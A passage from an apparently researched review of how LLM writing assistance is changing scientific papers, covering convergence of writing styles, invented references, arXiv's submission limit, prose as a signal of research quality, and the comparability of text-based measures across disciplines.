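Before ChatGPT, native speakers had the most varied vocabulary and non-native speakers the least. By November 2024 the three groups were close together, with non-native speakers slightly ahead. The results for complexity depended on the measure. On the Automated Readability Index, which uses word and sentence length, abstracts by non-native speakers became the hardest to read of the three groups, and Dalaman and colleagues say the gap may be widening. On the Gunning fog index, the three groups ended up at a similar level.

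Biomedical papers show a similar convergence in marker words. Holzwarth and colleagues found that before 2023 these words were much less common in papers from countries where English is not the main language than in papers from English-speaking countries, but by 2025 the two groups were very close. However, they measured the share of papers with at least one marker word. That share cannot exceed 100%, so the gap had to narrow once nearly every paper contained one. Counting marker words per thousand words would avoid this limit and be a better test.

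The two readings make different predictions about where variation disappears. The variation in any measure across a set of papers has two parts:

total variance = variance within language groups + variance between the groups' averages

Levelling reduces the differences between native and non-native speakers, while homogenisation reduces the differences within each group. In Dalaman and colleagues' data, the average type-token ratio over the whole period was 0.634 for native speakers and 0.628 for non-native speakers, with a standard deviation of 0.083 across individual abstracts. The gap between the groups accounts for far less than 1% of the total variance. Closing it completely would leave the overall variety on this measure almost unchanged, so any noticeable loss would have to come from writers within each group becoming more alike.

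Partial adoption makes the variance in readability scores harder to interpret. If a share β of authors use an LLM and it shifts their scores by d, the mixture of users and non-users adds β(1 − β)d² to the variance. This term is largest when half of authors use an LLM and disappears when all of them do. So the wider spread of readability that Neubauer and colleagues found in ophthalmology abstracts does not rule out homogenisation later.

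The best evidence for homogenisation comes from Liang and colleagues, who compared the distances between computer science abstracts. Their results suggested that LLMs had made the abstracts more alike. These distances depend on both subject and wording, so the abstracts may have grown closer in topic, style or both. Measuring the distances again without the technical terms would help to separate the two.

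Researchers could also test what authors are converging on. In Dalaman and colleagues' data, the reading level of abstracts rose for both native and non-native speakers, and non-native speakers' abstracts overtook native speakers'. If LLMs only helped non-native speakers catch up, their abstracts would move towards those that native speakers wrote in 2022, and native speakers' abstracts would not change. The data therefore fit a shift by both groups towards the style of LLMs better. A stronger test would compare recent abstracts by both groups with native speakers' abstracts from 2022 and with LLM text on the same topics.

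Similar wording does not necessarily mean similar ideas. In Kusumegi and colleagues' study, adopters of AI writing tools drew on a slightly wider range of sources. Filimonovic and colleagues cite a study by Hao and others in which AI raised scientists' output and citations but narrowed the range of topics studied, though that study examined AI as a research method, not as a writing aid.

### References to papers that do not exist

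Invented references are the clearest harm to reliability, because anyone can check whether a paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Some references failed to match even before ChatGPT because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the excess above that baseline rate.

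| Collection | Invented references, August 2025 | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% | 52 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 256 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 370 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 476 |

They estimate that papers in these four collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend to August continued. The rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Comparisons between other fields are less reliable because the method works less well for heavily mathematical papers and for fields that leave titles out of their references.

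LLM use is the most likely cause of the invented references, although the evidence is a correlation. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate of invented references rose with estimated LLM use in abstracts (r = 0.44), so differences in use account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, well after authors had started using LLMs to edit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that by then authors were also using AI search and research assistants to find literature.

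Most of the increase in unmatched references came from papers with one or a few bad references among many good ones, so a few careless authors can't explain it. The share of papers in which at least half of the references failed to match barely changed, except on SSRN, where it rose by two percentage points. Authors whose papers had unmatched references had 62% fewer earlier publications than their peers on arXiv and 73% fewer on SSRN. Small teams had higher rates of unmatched references than large ones.

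Invented references that named a real researcher tended to name a prominent one, with 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. Genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. This result and Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that adopters cite less-cited work can both hold, because a well-known author can write a little-cited paper. Authors who leave an invented reference in a paper are also probably less careful than the average adopter.

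Existing checks catch only a minority of invented references. arXiv's moderators reject papers with invented references disproportionately often, but an estimated 79% of such references still get through. Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, which still contained 85% of the invented references.

A separate audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found the same growth but far lower rates. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one biomedical paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent paper in 2023, one in 458 did in 2025, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports a total of 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Zhao and colleagues' rate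 for PubMed Central implies about 14 invented references for every 100 papers in August 2025, dozens of times the audit's rate.

Much of the difference probably comes from which references each team could check. Topaz and colleagues kept only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of them, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). A paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so most invented references were probably among those excluded. Practical Neurology adds that the team estimated how many of its detections were correct but not how many invented references it missed, and that it could not determine what caused the fabrications. Paper mills, which sell fake articles, are another possible cause.

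Zhao and colleagues' figure would be too high if another change after 2022 made references harder to match. It could also be too low, because they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference that other authors had copied could pass.

Few figures exist for single disciplines, and the counts are small. Arnold, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, checked 464 suspicious references in computing education by hand and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were invented. At the field's main conference, SIGCSE TS, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, and those 17 came from seven papers.

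### arXiv's limit on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited submitters in every field to two new papers each per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. She explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

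Growth was much faster in some fields than in others. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, notes that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years. Part of that increase reflects more research on AI, so the doubling of total submissions does not measure how much LLMs have sped up writing.

Avasthi objects that the limit ties the amount of science on record to the time volunteers can spare, and that rejected papers count towards it. She argues that a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. The limit will probably affect few people directly, since it allows 24 preprints a year and the average arXiv author in Qi and colleagues' data posted fewer than three. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

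Times Higher Education reported about 42,000 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September, compared with an average rise of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. Because October has one more day than September, submissions per day rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to show whether the limit has slowed growth, especially as authors with several papers ready could ask co-authors to submit them.

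## Whether polished writing still signals good research

Readers of a fast-growing literature need quick ways to pick out good work, and many have relied on the quality of the prose. Economists call a visible trait a signal if it indicates a hidden quality because people with that quality can acquire the trait more easily. A degree can signal ability to an employer even if the course taught nothing useful, because able students find it easier to get one.

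The older argument for treating good writing as a signal of good research has three steps:

1. Careful writing takes effort and command of the subject.
2. Good researchers tend to have more of both.
3. Careful writing is therefore some evidence that the research is good.

LLMs make prose easy to polish, which weakens the claim that careful writing takes effort and command of the subject. Good researchers may be as diligent and knowledgeable as ever, but their prose no longer shows it. Suppose half of the papers sent to a journal report good research, and that 80% of the good papers and 30% of the weak ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a 73% chance of being good. If LLMs raise both shares to 95%, the chance falls to 50%, the same as for a paper picked at random from the submissions.

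Writing quality could still signal research quality to some extent, even when authors use LLMs. An LLM can fix a clumsy sentence more easily than a muddled argument, so readers may still learn something about an author from how well a paper's argument is organised. Researchers have mostly tested for this signal with measures of word and sentence length, which don't capture organisation.

### The reversal

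Kusumegi and colleagues, whose preprint data showed authors posting more after they adopted LLMs, used the same data to test whether polished writing still signals good research. They measured the complexity of the writing as the Flesch score with its sign reversed, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for merit. The sample was about 178,000 papers on arXiv, 59,000 on bioRxiv and 32,000 on SSRN, all posted since the start of 2023.

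More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without detected LLM use, but a lower chance among papers with it. This reversal appeared in all three repositories and remained when Kusumegi and colleagues controlled for field and month of posting. It also remained when they replaced the Flesch score with syllables per word, the share of participial clauses (such as "demonstrating enhanced sensitivity"), or the amount of promotional language.

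Kusumegi and colleagues then repeated the test on the 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that makes its reviews public even for rejected papers. More complex prose was associated with higher review scores for papers written without LLM assistance and lower scores for LLM-assisted papers. They conclude that complex LLM-generated language often disguises weak research.

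### Does the reversal show what it seems to?

Publication by June 2024 partly measures speed. A preprint posted that spring had only a few months to be published, which often takes longer, so a strong paper still under review at a slow, selective journal would count as a failure. The ICLR test avoids this problem because reviewers scored every submission in the same round.

Review scores are also an imperfect measure of merit. Using simulations based on ICLR ratings, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimate in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that in 2023 the conference rejected one in eight of the papers that would rank in the top tenth over many independent reviews, and that in the 2027 round it rejected one in four. Random errors like these would make a relation between prose and merit harder to see but would not reverse it. A systematic dislike of LLM-sounding prose would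 be more serious, because reviewers could then mark down sound research for its style.

Detection could also distort the comparison, because authors who heavily edit an LLM's text count as unassisted. If those authors are also the more careful researchers, the assisted group will contain disproportionately many less careful ones, who kept the text the model gave them.

The main difficulty is that if anyone can produce complex prose with an LLM, it should stop indicating merit, but there is no obvious reason for it to indicate weak research. A negative relation between complexity and merit would arise if researchers with weaker papers left more of the writing to an LLM. Complexity would then measure how much they relied on the LLM, and their research might have been just as weak without it.

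The best evidence on this comes from *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), which examined all 6,957 first submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026, including those never published. The detector Pangram scored each abstract from 0% (human) to 100% (AI). The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
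|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light AI use was not associated with visibly worse results, but heavy use was associated with far worse ones, even among equally readable papers. However, when Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, AI use no longer made a significant difference. This fits the explanation that weaker authors rely more on LLMs, but does not prove it. Few people submit to one journal often enough to have manuscripts with different levels of AI use on record, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Gartenberg and colleagues also think it unlikely that editors recognised the AI text, which is less plausible for submissions from 2025 and 2026 than for earlier ones.

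*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reports similar results from ICLR. In 2024 and 2025, reviewers who did not use an LLM gave LLM-assisted papers an average rating of 4.15, against 5.12 for other papers. They also scored the assisted papers lower on presentation (2.30 against 2.61), the one category where polish should have helped. Reviewers who used LLMs rated assisted papers 0.63 points higher than the other reviewers did, but rated other papers only 0.25 points higher. Sharma and colleagues found that this difference arose because reviewers who used LLMs were more lenient towards weak papers, and more of the assisted papers were weak.

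### Whether complex prose was ever a good sign

Kusumegi and colleagues take it as established that complex writing used to go with merit, but the experiment they cite, in *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), tested something close to the opposite. Professional editors spent about six hours on each of 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand, following a guideline to use simple, familiar words. The reading level of the introductions fell from grade 15.3 to 14.7. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones. None of them saw both versions of any paper or knew that some had been edited.

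Economists rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations higher in quality and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference, from a base of 59%. The gain in acceptance was 11 points for papers that had been poorly written and about 6 for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. Reviewers typically spent under five minutes on a paper, so the result applies best to quick decisions such as desk rejection.

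Because both versions reported the same research, the experiment shows that prose influences a reader's opinion of the work as well as reflecting its quality. Publication and review scores are therefore weaker measures of merit. Among papers written without AI assistance, complex prose may have been associated with success partly because it impressed reviewers. An older experiment supports that possibility. According to Feld and colleagues, the marketing scholar J. Scott Armstrong reported in 1980 that academics thought less of management papers after he had made their conclusions easier to read. He altered only four papers and did the editing himself.

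Observational studies also disagree about whether easier or harder prose did better before LLMs. At *Organization Science*, abstracts that were easier to read had a lower risk of desk rejection. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports that easier papers did slightly better at ICLR from 2017 to 2023, although the effects were weak. In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026) repeated that analysis on the abstracts as first submitted and found that harder ones did better.

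The version of the text matters because authors revise after review, and those whose papers are accepted revise more often. Zheng found that 72% of the ICLR abstracts in a sample from 2021 had changed since submission. A study that uses the current text may therefore compare reviewers' scores with wording they never read.

### Did the reviewers change, or the papers?

In the main study, Zheng tested whether reviewers have stopped rewarding complex vocabulary, using 124,615 human reviews of 32,638 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025. For each year, Zheng estimated how much higher papers scored when their abstracts used more long words from outside the field's technical vocabulary. In 2018, an abstract one standard deviation above average on this measure was associated with a score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By 2025, the difference was −0.015, or about zero.

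This fall could mean that reviewers had changed their standards or that the papers with long words had changed. To find out which, Zheng used 81,850 reviews of the same submissions, all written in early 2025 by one family of LLMs from a single prompt. If the LLMs judged every year's papers in the same way, their reviews should reflect changes in the papers but not in human taste. The LLMs' reward for long words barely moved, from 0.080 to 0.082, so Zheng concludes that the human reviewers had changed. The same analysis on 40 random word lists produced no comparable shift.

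The conclusion depends on the machine reviewer being able to detect a decline in the quality of papers with long words. Sharma and colleagues found that reviews written entirely by an LLM give papers similar ratings and fail to separate good papers from bad. If that was true of Zheng's machine reviewer, the research in papers with long words could have become weaker without lowering the machine's scores. Human reviewers might then have been responding to the research rather than the vocabulary.

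The timing also doesn't match ChatGPT's release neatly. The human figure had already dropped to 0.018 in 2020, then recovered to 0.080 in 2022. It fell to 0.015 for the 2023 conference, whose papers were written before ChatGPT came out. Zheng's formal test still finds the clearest change after 2022, which fits economic models in which readers give less weight to a trait once it becomes easy to fake. But Zheng points out that a simple change in taste would produce the same pattern.

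Polished writing was never a strong signal of good research. Zheng's four measures (long general words, technical jargon, variation in sentence length, and abstract length) together explained about 2% of the variation in human scores in 2018 and 0.2% in 2025. ICLR reviewers therefore lost little information when long words stopped being linked to higher scores. They still give slightly higher scores to abstracts with varied sentence lengths, which have become a little rarer since 2023.

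### An unfair signal, and what might replace it

The loss of this signal is good news for many authors. Fluent English signals good research only if better researchers find it easier to produce, but that ease has always depended on where an author grew up and whether they could pay an editor. Only four of the 22 students in the experiment by Feld and colleagues were native speakers of English, and six hours of writing help made their papers look better without changing the research. LLMs now offer similar help at almost no cost, and Dalaman and colleagues found that the vocabulary of native and non-native speakers has converged.

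There is little sign so far that AI polishing has made editors' decisions fairer. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries were desk-rejected at a rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, even for papers with similar readability and AI scores. Using an LLM did not narrow the gap. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that topic, methods and theoretical framing may contribute, which polishing can do little to change. Among papers sent out for review, heavier AI use was associated with more rejections for the other teams, but not for teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries.

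Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on prose may turn to authors' reputations and affiliations, which would undo some of the benefit to outsiders. They present no data for this prediction, but reputation and connections already mattered before LLMs. Feld and colleagues cite a study of the *Journal of Human Resources* in which having once been an editor's colleague raised a author's chance of passing the editor's initial screening by 3.7 percentage points. The danger is greatest where the person making the first decision can see authors' names, which conferences such as ICLR hide from reviewers.

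Reading every paper more closely would be fairer, but it would take a lot of reviewers' time. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 took 188 working years. To match the number of reviews per paper in 2026, reviewers would have to spend roughly another 50 working years, and the selection would improve only slightly.

Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that specialised LLMs could check claims and flag inconsistent methods. Mathijs de Vaan, one of the team, says in CEP's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the next step is to find out whether LLMs can identify the more rigorous articles. LLMs that only score papers are a poor substitute for human reviewers here, because they respond to the polish that is now easy to produce. Zheng's machine reviewer still gave higher scores for long words in 2025. In *LLM-REVal*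 (2025), the average score that LLM reviewers gave to human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after an LLM polished 40% of the text without changing the results.

How confident a paper sounds also affects its scores. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), six LLMs reviewed 504 ICLR 2026 papers, along with versions rewritten to sound more or less confident. All six gave the less confident versions lower scores than the originals. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the more confident versions above the originals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them below, and the other two models showed no significant difference.

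## Whether writing-based measures can be compared across disciplines

Reviewers can now infer less about a single paper from polished prose, and a similar problem affects averages for whole disciplines. Scores computed from the text of papers used to depend on how a discipline's authors write, but now they also depend on how many of those authors use an LLM and how it changes their prose. This applies to readability scores, counts of promotional words, and the marker-word estimates that researchers use to measure LLM use.

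### What comparability requires

Survey researchers have a precise term for the property at stake. Suppose that people in one country tend to give higher ratings than people in another country who hold the same opinion. A difference between the two averages then doesn't show a difference of opinion. A measure has measurement invariance if the same underlying trait gives the same score in every group. With disciplines as the groups, and the difficulty of a text as the trait, this means that for every level of difficulty t:

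expected score (difficulty t, discipline A) = expected score (difficulty t, discipline B)

The strict version of the condition applies to the whole spread of scores as well as the average. Researchers usually test it with a linear model for each group:

score = a + b × trait + error

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data, describes three levels of invariance. At the lowest, the same items measure the trait in each group. At the second, the slope (b) relating each item to the trait is also equal across groups, so a one-unit rise in the trait has the same meaning everywhere. At the third, the intercept (a) is equal too. According to *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning*, only the third level allows a fair comparison of group averages. Without it, a norm specific to one group raises or lowers that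 group's scores.

Some comparisons between disciplines would have failed this test before LLMs existed. Rangarajan and Krishnan found 4.30 acronyms per 100 words in PubMed abstracts in 2024 and 2.80 in abstracts from the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The medical abstracts may still be easier for their readers, because many of their acronyms are standard ones, such as CI for confidence interval. About 89% of machine learning acronyms appear fewer than ten times, compared with 79% across science. The same number of acronyms would therefore be harder on readers in machine learning.

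Whether scores can be compared across disciplines also depends on what they are meant to measure. The Flesch score is comparable as a summary of word and sentence length, because the formula is the same for every text. But researchers usually use it to indicate something else, such as how a discipline's authors write or how hard its papers are to read. LLM editing clearly distorts the score as a measure of how authors write. Its effect on the score as a measure of reading difficulty is less obvious, since a reader has to cope with long words whether a person or an LLM chose them. But an LLM may also improve a text's order and flow, which the formula doesn't measure, so an edited abstract and an unedited one with the same score may not be equally hard to read.

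### The argument that comparability has failed

The case against comparing disciplines after 2022 rests on three premises:

1. LLM editing changes the score of a paper.
2. Disciplines differ in the share of papers that are assisted, and in when that share rose.
3. The size of the change differs between disciplines.

The conclusion follows from the first premise and either of the others. If β is the prevalence in a discipline and s is the average change that assistance makes to a paper's score, then

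observed average = average without LLMs + β × s

Readers see only the total gap between disciplines A and B, which is the gap that would exist without LLMs, plus (β × s in A) minus (β × s in B).

The first premise has the best support. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o polish 1,000 abstracts that researchers in China had written in 2020, then compared each polished version with its original. The polished versions had longer words and simpler sentence structure. The result held for models from three other developers, several versions of ChatGPT, three different prompts, and abstracts by native English speakers. Because each abstract was compared with its own original, changes in topic or fashion can't explain the result.

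The size of the change is much less certain than its direction. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) describes using GPT-3.5 to revise abstracts under six instructions, including correcting grammar, increasing formality and improving readability. In its example, each instruction produced a substantially different text. The change a model makes to a text therefore depends on what authors ask for, not only on the model. For some measures even the direction is in doubt, since studies disagree about whether hedging and lexical diversity have increased or decreased.

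Evidence that prevalence differs across disciplines is strong for 2024 and weaker for later years. Liang and colleagues' estimate for September 2024 was about three times as high for computer science abstracts as for mathematics. Since then, estimates for biomedicine and astronomy have come close to 90%, so the differences may be closing, although prevalence could still be much lower in the humanities and law. Even if every discipline ends up at the same level, differences in when they adopted the tools will continue to affect any comparison that includes papers from 2023 to 2025.

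The third premise is the least well supported. Lin and colleagues also analyzed 21.36 million abstracts from January 2020 to November 2024. Vocabulary became more complex and sentence structure simpler in all 26 subfields, but by different amounts. When they compared authors in China with native speakers, the social sciences showed the largest gains in word sophistication. These changes in published abstracts reflect both how common AI use is and how much it shifts the writing. The polishing experiment could separate the two, but it compared author groups, not disciplines. The size of the shift differed between Chinese and English-speaking authors, and most of the original differences between the two groups' writing remained after polishing.

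Differences in the direction of change are better evidence than differences in size that AI assistance affects disciplines differently. If assistance had the same effect on every paper, a discipline with more assisted papers would change more, but none would change in the opposite direction. Hubarava and Ineichen found that the trend in hedging turned downward after November 2022 in all three arXiv groups and upward on medRxiv. The difference could come from what medical authors ask an LLM to do, or from how an LLM handles clinical abstracts.

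The upward change in hedging on medRxiv could also come from the pandemic. Hubarava and Ineichen measured the change in hedging's trend, not its level, and medRxiv's earlier trend covers mostly pandemic months. If hedging was falling in those years and then stopped falling, their method would show an upward change. The opposite directions therefore suggest, but don't prove, that LLMs affect disciplines differently.

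### A gap made entirely by use

In a hypothetical example, two disciplines both had an average Flesch score of 30 before 2023 and would still average 30 today without LLMs. LLM assistance lowers a paper's score by 10 points.

| Situation | Discipline A | Discipline B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 80% of A and 40% of B assisted, shift of 10 in both | 30 − 8 = 22 | 30 − 4 = 26 | 4 |
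| 80% of both assisted, shift of 10 in both | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 80% of both assisted, shift of 10 in A and 4 in B | 30 − 8 = 22 | 30 − 3.2 = 26.8 | 4.8 |

In the second row, differences in LLM use account for the whole four-point gap. A researcher who didn't know the prevalence of LLM use would conclude that A's authors write less readably than B's. In the third row, the gap has closed because B now uses LLMs as often as A. In the last row, the two disciplines also use LLMs equally often, but the gap is larger than when B used them half as much, so equal adoption isn't enough to make the disciplines comparable.

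LLM use can also hide a real difference. If A's authors would have scored 34 without LLMs and B's authors 30, both would now score 26 with the prevalences in the second row.

Shifts of this size are plausible. Flesch scores for papers at CHI, the human–computer interaction conference, fell by about seven points between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, although LLMs may not have caused all of the drop. Qi and colleagues' evidence is less helpful because they describe a fall of two to three points from 2022 across four preprint servers, but summarize the same analysis as showing stable readability.

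The same reasoning applies to Rangarajan and Krishnan's comparison of machine learning with the rest of arXiv. They found that the Flesch score fell faster in machine learning and concluded that the accelerated decline was specific to that field. LLMs can't explain the whole decline, because the formulas show machine learning abstracts getting harder to read from about 2015, well before ChatGPT, and the trend speeding up from 2020. But the decline steepened again after late 2022, as it would if machine learning authors simply used LLMs more than other arXiv authors, and the figures for 2024 suggest that they did.

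### One word list or many

Marker-word estimates are also writing-based measures, and the same test applies to them. The trait is the share of papers written with LLM assistance and the score is the estimate, so two fields with equal shares should get equal estimates.

One part of the test is easy to run because true prevalence before ChatGPT was close to zero everywhere. Liang and colleagues' method passed, with similar false-positive rates for all the groups they describe. Elazar and Antoniak's mixture model failed because its false-positive rate was far higher for reviews than for other papers. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) also reports scores above zero before 2023, and attributes them to standardised academic prose and earlier tools such as grammar checkers. If so, a discipline with more formulaic prose would score higher even with no LLM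 use.

Passing at zero doesn't guarantee that a method responds equally to rising use. Suppose that half the papers in two fields are assisted, and that 20% of unassisted papers in both contain a word from the list. In the first field, 60% of assisted papers contain one. In the second, LLMs tend to add other words, so only 40% do. The frequency gap, which is prevalence multiplied by the difference between assisted and unassisted papers, is

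0.5 × (60% − 20%) = 20 points in the first field

0.5 × (40% − 20%) = 10 points in the second

Kobak and colleagues used the same two sets of words for every field, country and journal. They acknowledge that some groups may have marker words of their own, but argue that using the same words "ensures a fair and consistent comparison". A shared list prevents researchers from raising one field's figure by choosing words that suit it, and anyone can check what they counted. But the list can still be more sensitive in some fields than in others, as in the example. Kobak and colleagues don't attribute the differences between fields entirely to adoption. They argue that true use across biomedicine may be closer to their highest bounds, because those may come from the groups whose LLM use is easiest to detect.

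Saad and Ting built a word list from astronomy papers. They accepted a word only if it was already in use at a stable frequency before 2020, rose at least 60% above its expected level in 2023 and 2024, and spread across all eight subject classes of astronomy. The last rule separates style from subject matter. It excluded vocabulary about pulsar timing, for example, which became more common after astronomers reported signs of a gravitational-wave background in 2023. Of the 34 words that passed, only four were on the list that Saad and Ting had borrowed from biomedicine and computer science.

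The astronomy list gave an estimate of 80% for 2025 and the borrowed list gave 67%. Both figures come from the faster approximation, which gives higher estimates than Saad and Ting's main model. The intervals overlap (68% to 90% and 56% to 79%), so the true difference between the lists may be smaller than 13 points. But 13 points is more than half of the 21-point spread that Saad and Ting found between the eight classes. The choice of list alone could produce a difference of that size between astronomy, measured with its own list, and biology, measured with a borrowed one.

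Field-specific word lists use the same selection rule in every field, but the words can differ. If the rule works equally well everywhere, each list captures the words LLMs add in that field, and sensitivity should be closer to equal across fields. But the rule may work less well in small fields, which have fewer papers from which to judge whether a word's earlier frequency was stable, and in fields without clear subfields, which can't use the rule about spread across subfields. Lists for these fields may therefore include more subject vocabulary.

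Saad and Ting's main model is a compromise because it counts the same words in every subject class but lets their baseline and the LLM effect vary by class. This would suit comparisons between disciplines better than either kind of list alone. But it needs examples of assisted papers from each discipline, and these are scarce. Saad and Ting had an average of only 49 papers with declarations per class, so the estimate for any one class depends heavily on the other classes.

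### Promotion and originality

The problem extends to measures of promotional language. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, analyzed 17 million articles from 23 fields, published between 2000 and 2024. They counted 139 "hype" terms in abstracts, including "novel", "critical", "significant" and "robust", and found that the rate rose steadily in every field and faster from 2023. But "significant" is often a statistical term in psychology, and "novel" usually refers to a book in literary studies. This affects trends within a field less than comparisons of levels between fields, since a field's ordinary uses of these words probably change slowly.

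After 2022, even the trends are hard to compare across fields. "Comprehensive" and "robust" are on both the hype list and Saad and Ting's list of marker words. An LLM that inserts "comprehensive" into an abstract raises the hype score even if the author is claiming no more than before, so a field with more LLM use would seem to have become more boastful.

Cunningham and colleagues also scored abstracts for signs of AI use, using 300 terms that were much more common in AI-generated abstracts than in human ones. They took the terms from samples in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so they expected the score to be biased towards those subjects and focused their discussion of it there. This avoids the least reliable comparisons but provides little information about the humanities.

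Measures of originality face a similar difficulty. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) measured how much of a paper's text resembles recent work. They searched CORE, a database of open-access research, for eight topics, including astrophysics, chemistry, medicine and psychology. For each topic and year from 2015 to 2025, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the preceding five years. They cut the papers into passages of 160 words or numbers and used a language model to represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers. Two passages matched if they had nearly the same list and shared at least six distinctive terms.

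The average share of text that matched recent work was stable at 0.43% from 2015 to 2020 and then rose to 1.34% in 2025. It increased in all eight fields, but by very different amounts. The rise began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so LLMs can't be the only cause. Doron-Arad and Mossel call LLMs a plausible contributor and don't claim to have established the main cause.

Their checks also show that a field's habits can affect the score. They used a filter to remove passages of generic machine learning content. In a separate test on machine learning papers, the share in 2025 was 2.78 times the earlier average with the filter and 3.41 times without it. The filter made almost no difference in bioinformatics. The choice of database also affects the score. In Europe PMC, where they repeated the study on three topics, the average for 2015 to 2020 was 1.56%, more than three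 times the average for all eight topics in CORE. A score of 1% can therefore mean different things in different samples.

To compare ideas more directly, Doron-Arad and Mossel had one LLM summarize each matched passage in at most 20 words and another judge, from the summaries alone, whether two passages made the same point. The second LLM found 139 such pairs in 2025, compared with about 26 a year from 2015 to 2020. This step removes much of the effect of wording, but it only covers passages that had already matched on the first test, so if polishing makes more passages match, it also sends more pairs to the second test.

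It is reasonable to infer that polishing raises these similarity scores, because LLMs favour common phrasing. However, there appears to be no direct test of this and no evidence on whether the effect differs between disciplines. Researchers could test both by having an LLM polish papers from 2015 to 2020 in each of the eight fields and comparing the scores before and after.

### Comparing each discipline with its own past

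A common remedy is to compare each discipline with its own earlier scores. This removes differences between disciplines that stay constant over time, such as the long chemical names that lower Flesch scores in chemistry. It can show which discipline has changed most, but not which is harder to read, and a change after 2022 may still reflect other causes as well as LLM use.

Researchers often also divide the change by the discipline's earlier variation. Hubarava and Ineichen's figures for the Flesch–Kincaid grade level show how much this division matters.

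| Preprint abstracts | Extra change per year, in school grades | Extra change per year, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0.54 | 3.44 |
| Quantitative biology | 0.55 | 2.79 |
| Statistics | 0.36 | 1.85 |
| medRxiv | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Writing in artificial intelligence and quantitative biology changed by the same amount when measured in school grades, but artificial intelligence changed almost a quarter more when measured in standard deviations. The standard deviations reflect how much the monthly averages varied before ChatGPT, and averages based on fewer papers vary more. The study had about ten times as many papers in artificial intelligence as in quantitative biology, so the number of papers may account for some of the gap in standard deviations. Reporting both scales would let readers see when a ranking of disciplines depends on the scale used.

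### Rates per word and neutral words

Rates per word remove the effect of document length, which varies across disciplines. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, the average abstract had 129 words in mathematics and 233 in agricultural and food science. But a given word's rate would still differ between two fields with equal LLM use if LLMs add that word more often in one of them.

Neutral control words can expose false positives, but every discipline needs its own set, because a word like Saad and Ting's "redshift" is no use as a control in history papers. Control words also don't measure how strongly an LLM changes the style of a field's papers. They may not be neutral either. Saad and Ting point out that some of the small rise in their control words may come from LLMs, in which case subtracting it would remove part of the real effect.

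Readability has no obvious equivalent of a neutral word, but similarity measures do. Doron-Arad and Mossel compared bioinformatics papers with older papers on climate change and found almost no matches, as expected. They ran this check for only one field. It shows that the method doesn't find matches between unrelated topics, but not whether polishing has made papers on the same topic more alike.

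### Matching papers and sections

Matching papers by their authors' language removes differences that come only from who writes in each discipline. These can be as large as the differences between disciplines. Matching by journal works well within a field. For example, Lin and colleagues compared abstracts by Chinese and native English-speaking authors in the same journals. Matching by journal is much harder between disciplines because historians and chemists rarely publish in the same place. Researchers can use the few broad journals and publishers that cover both, but the papers in them may not be typical of either discipline.

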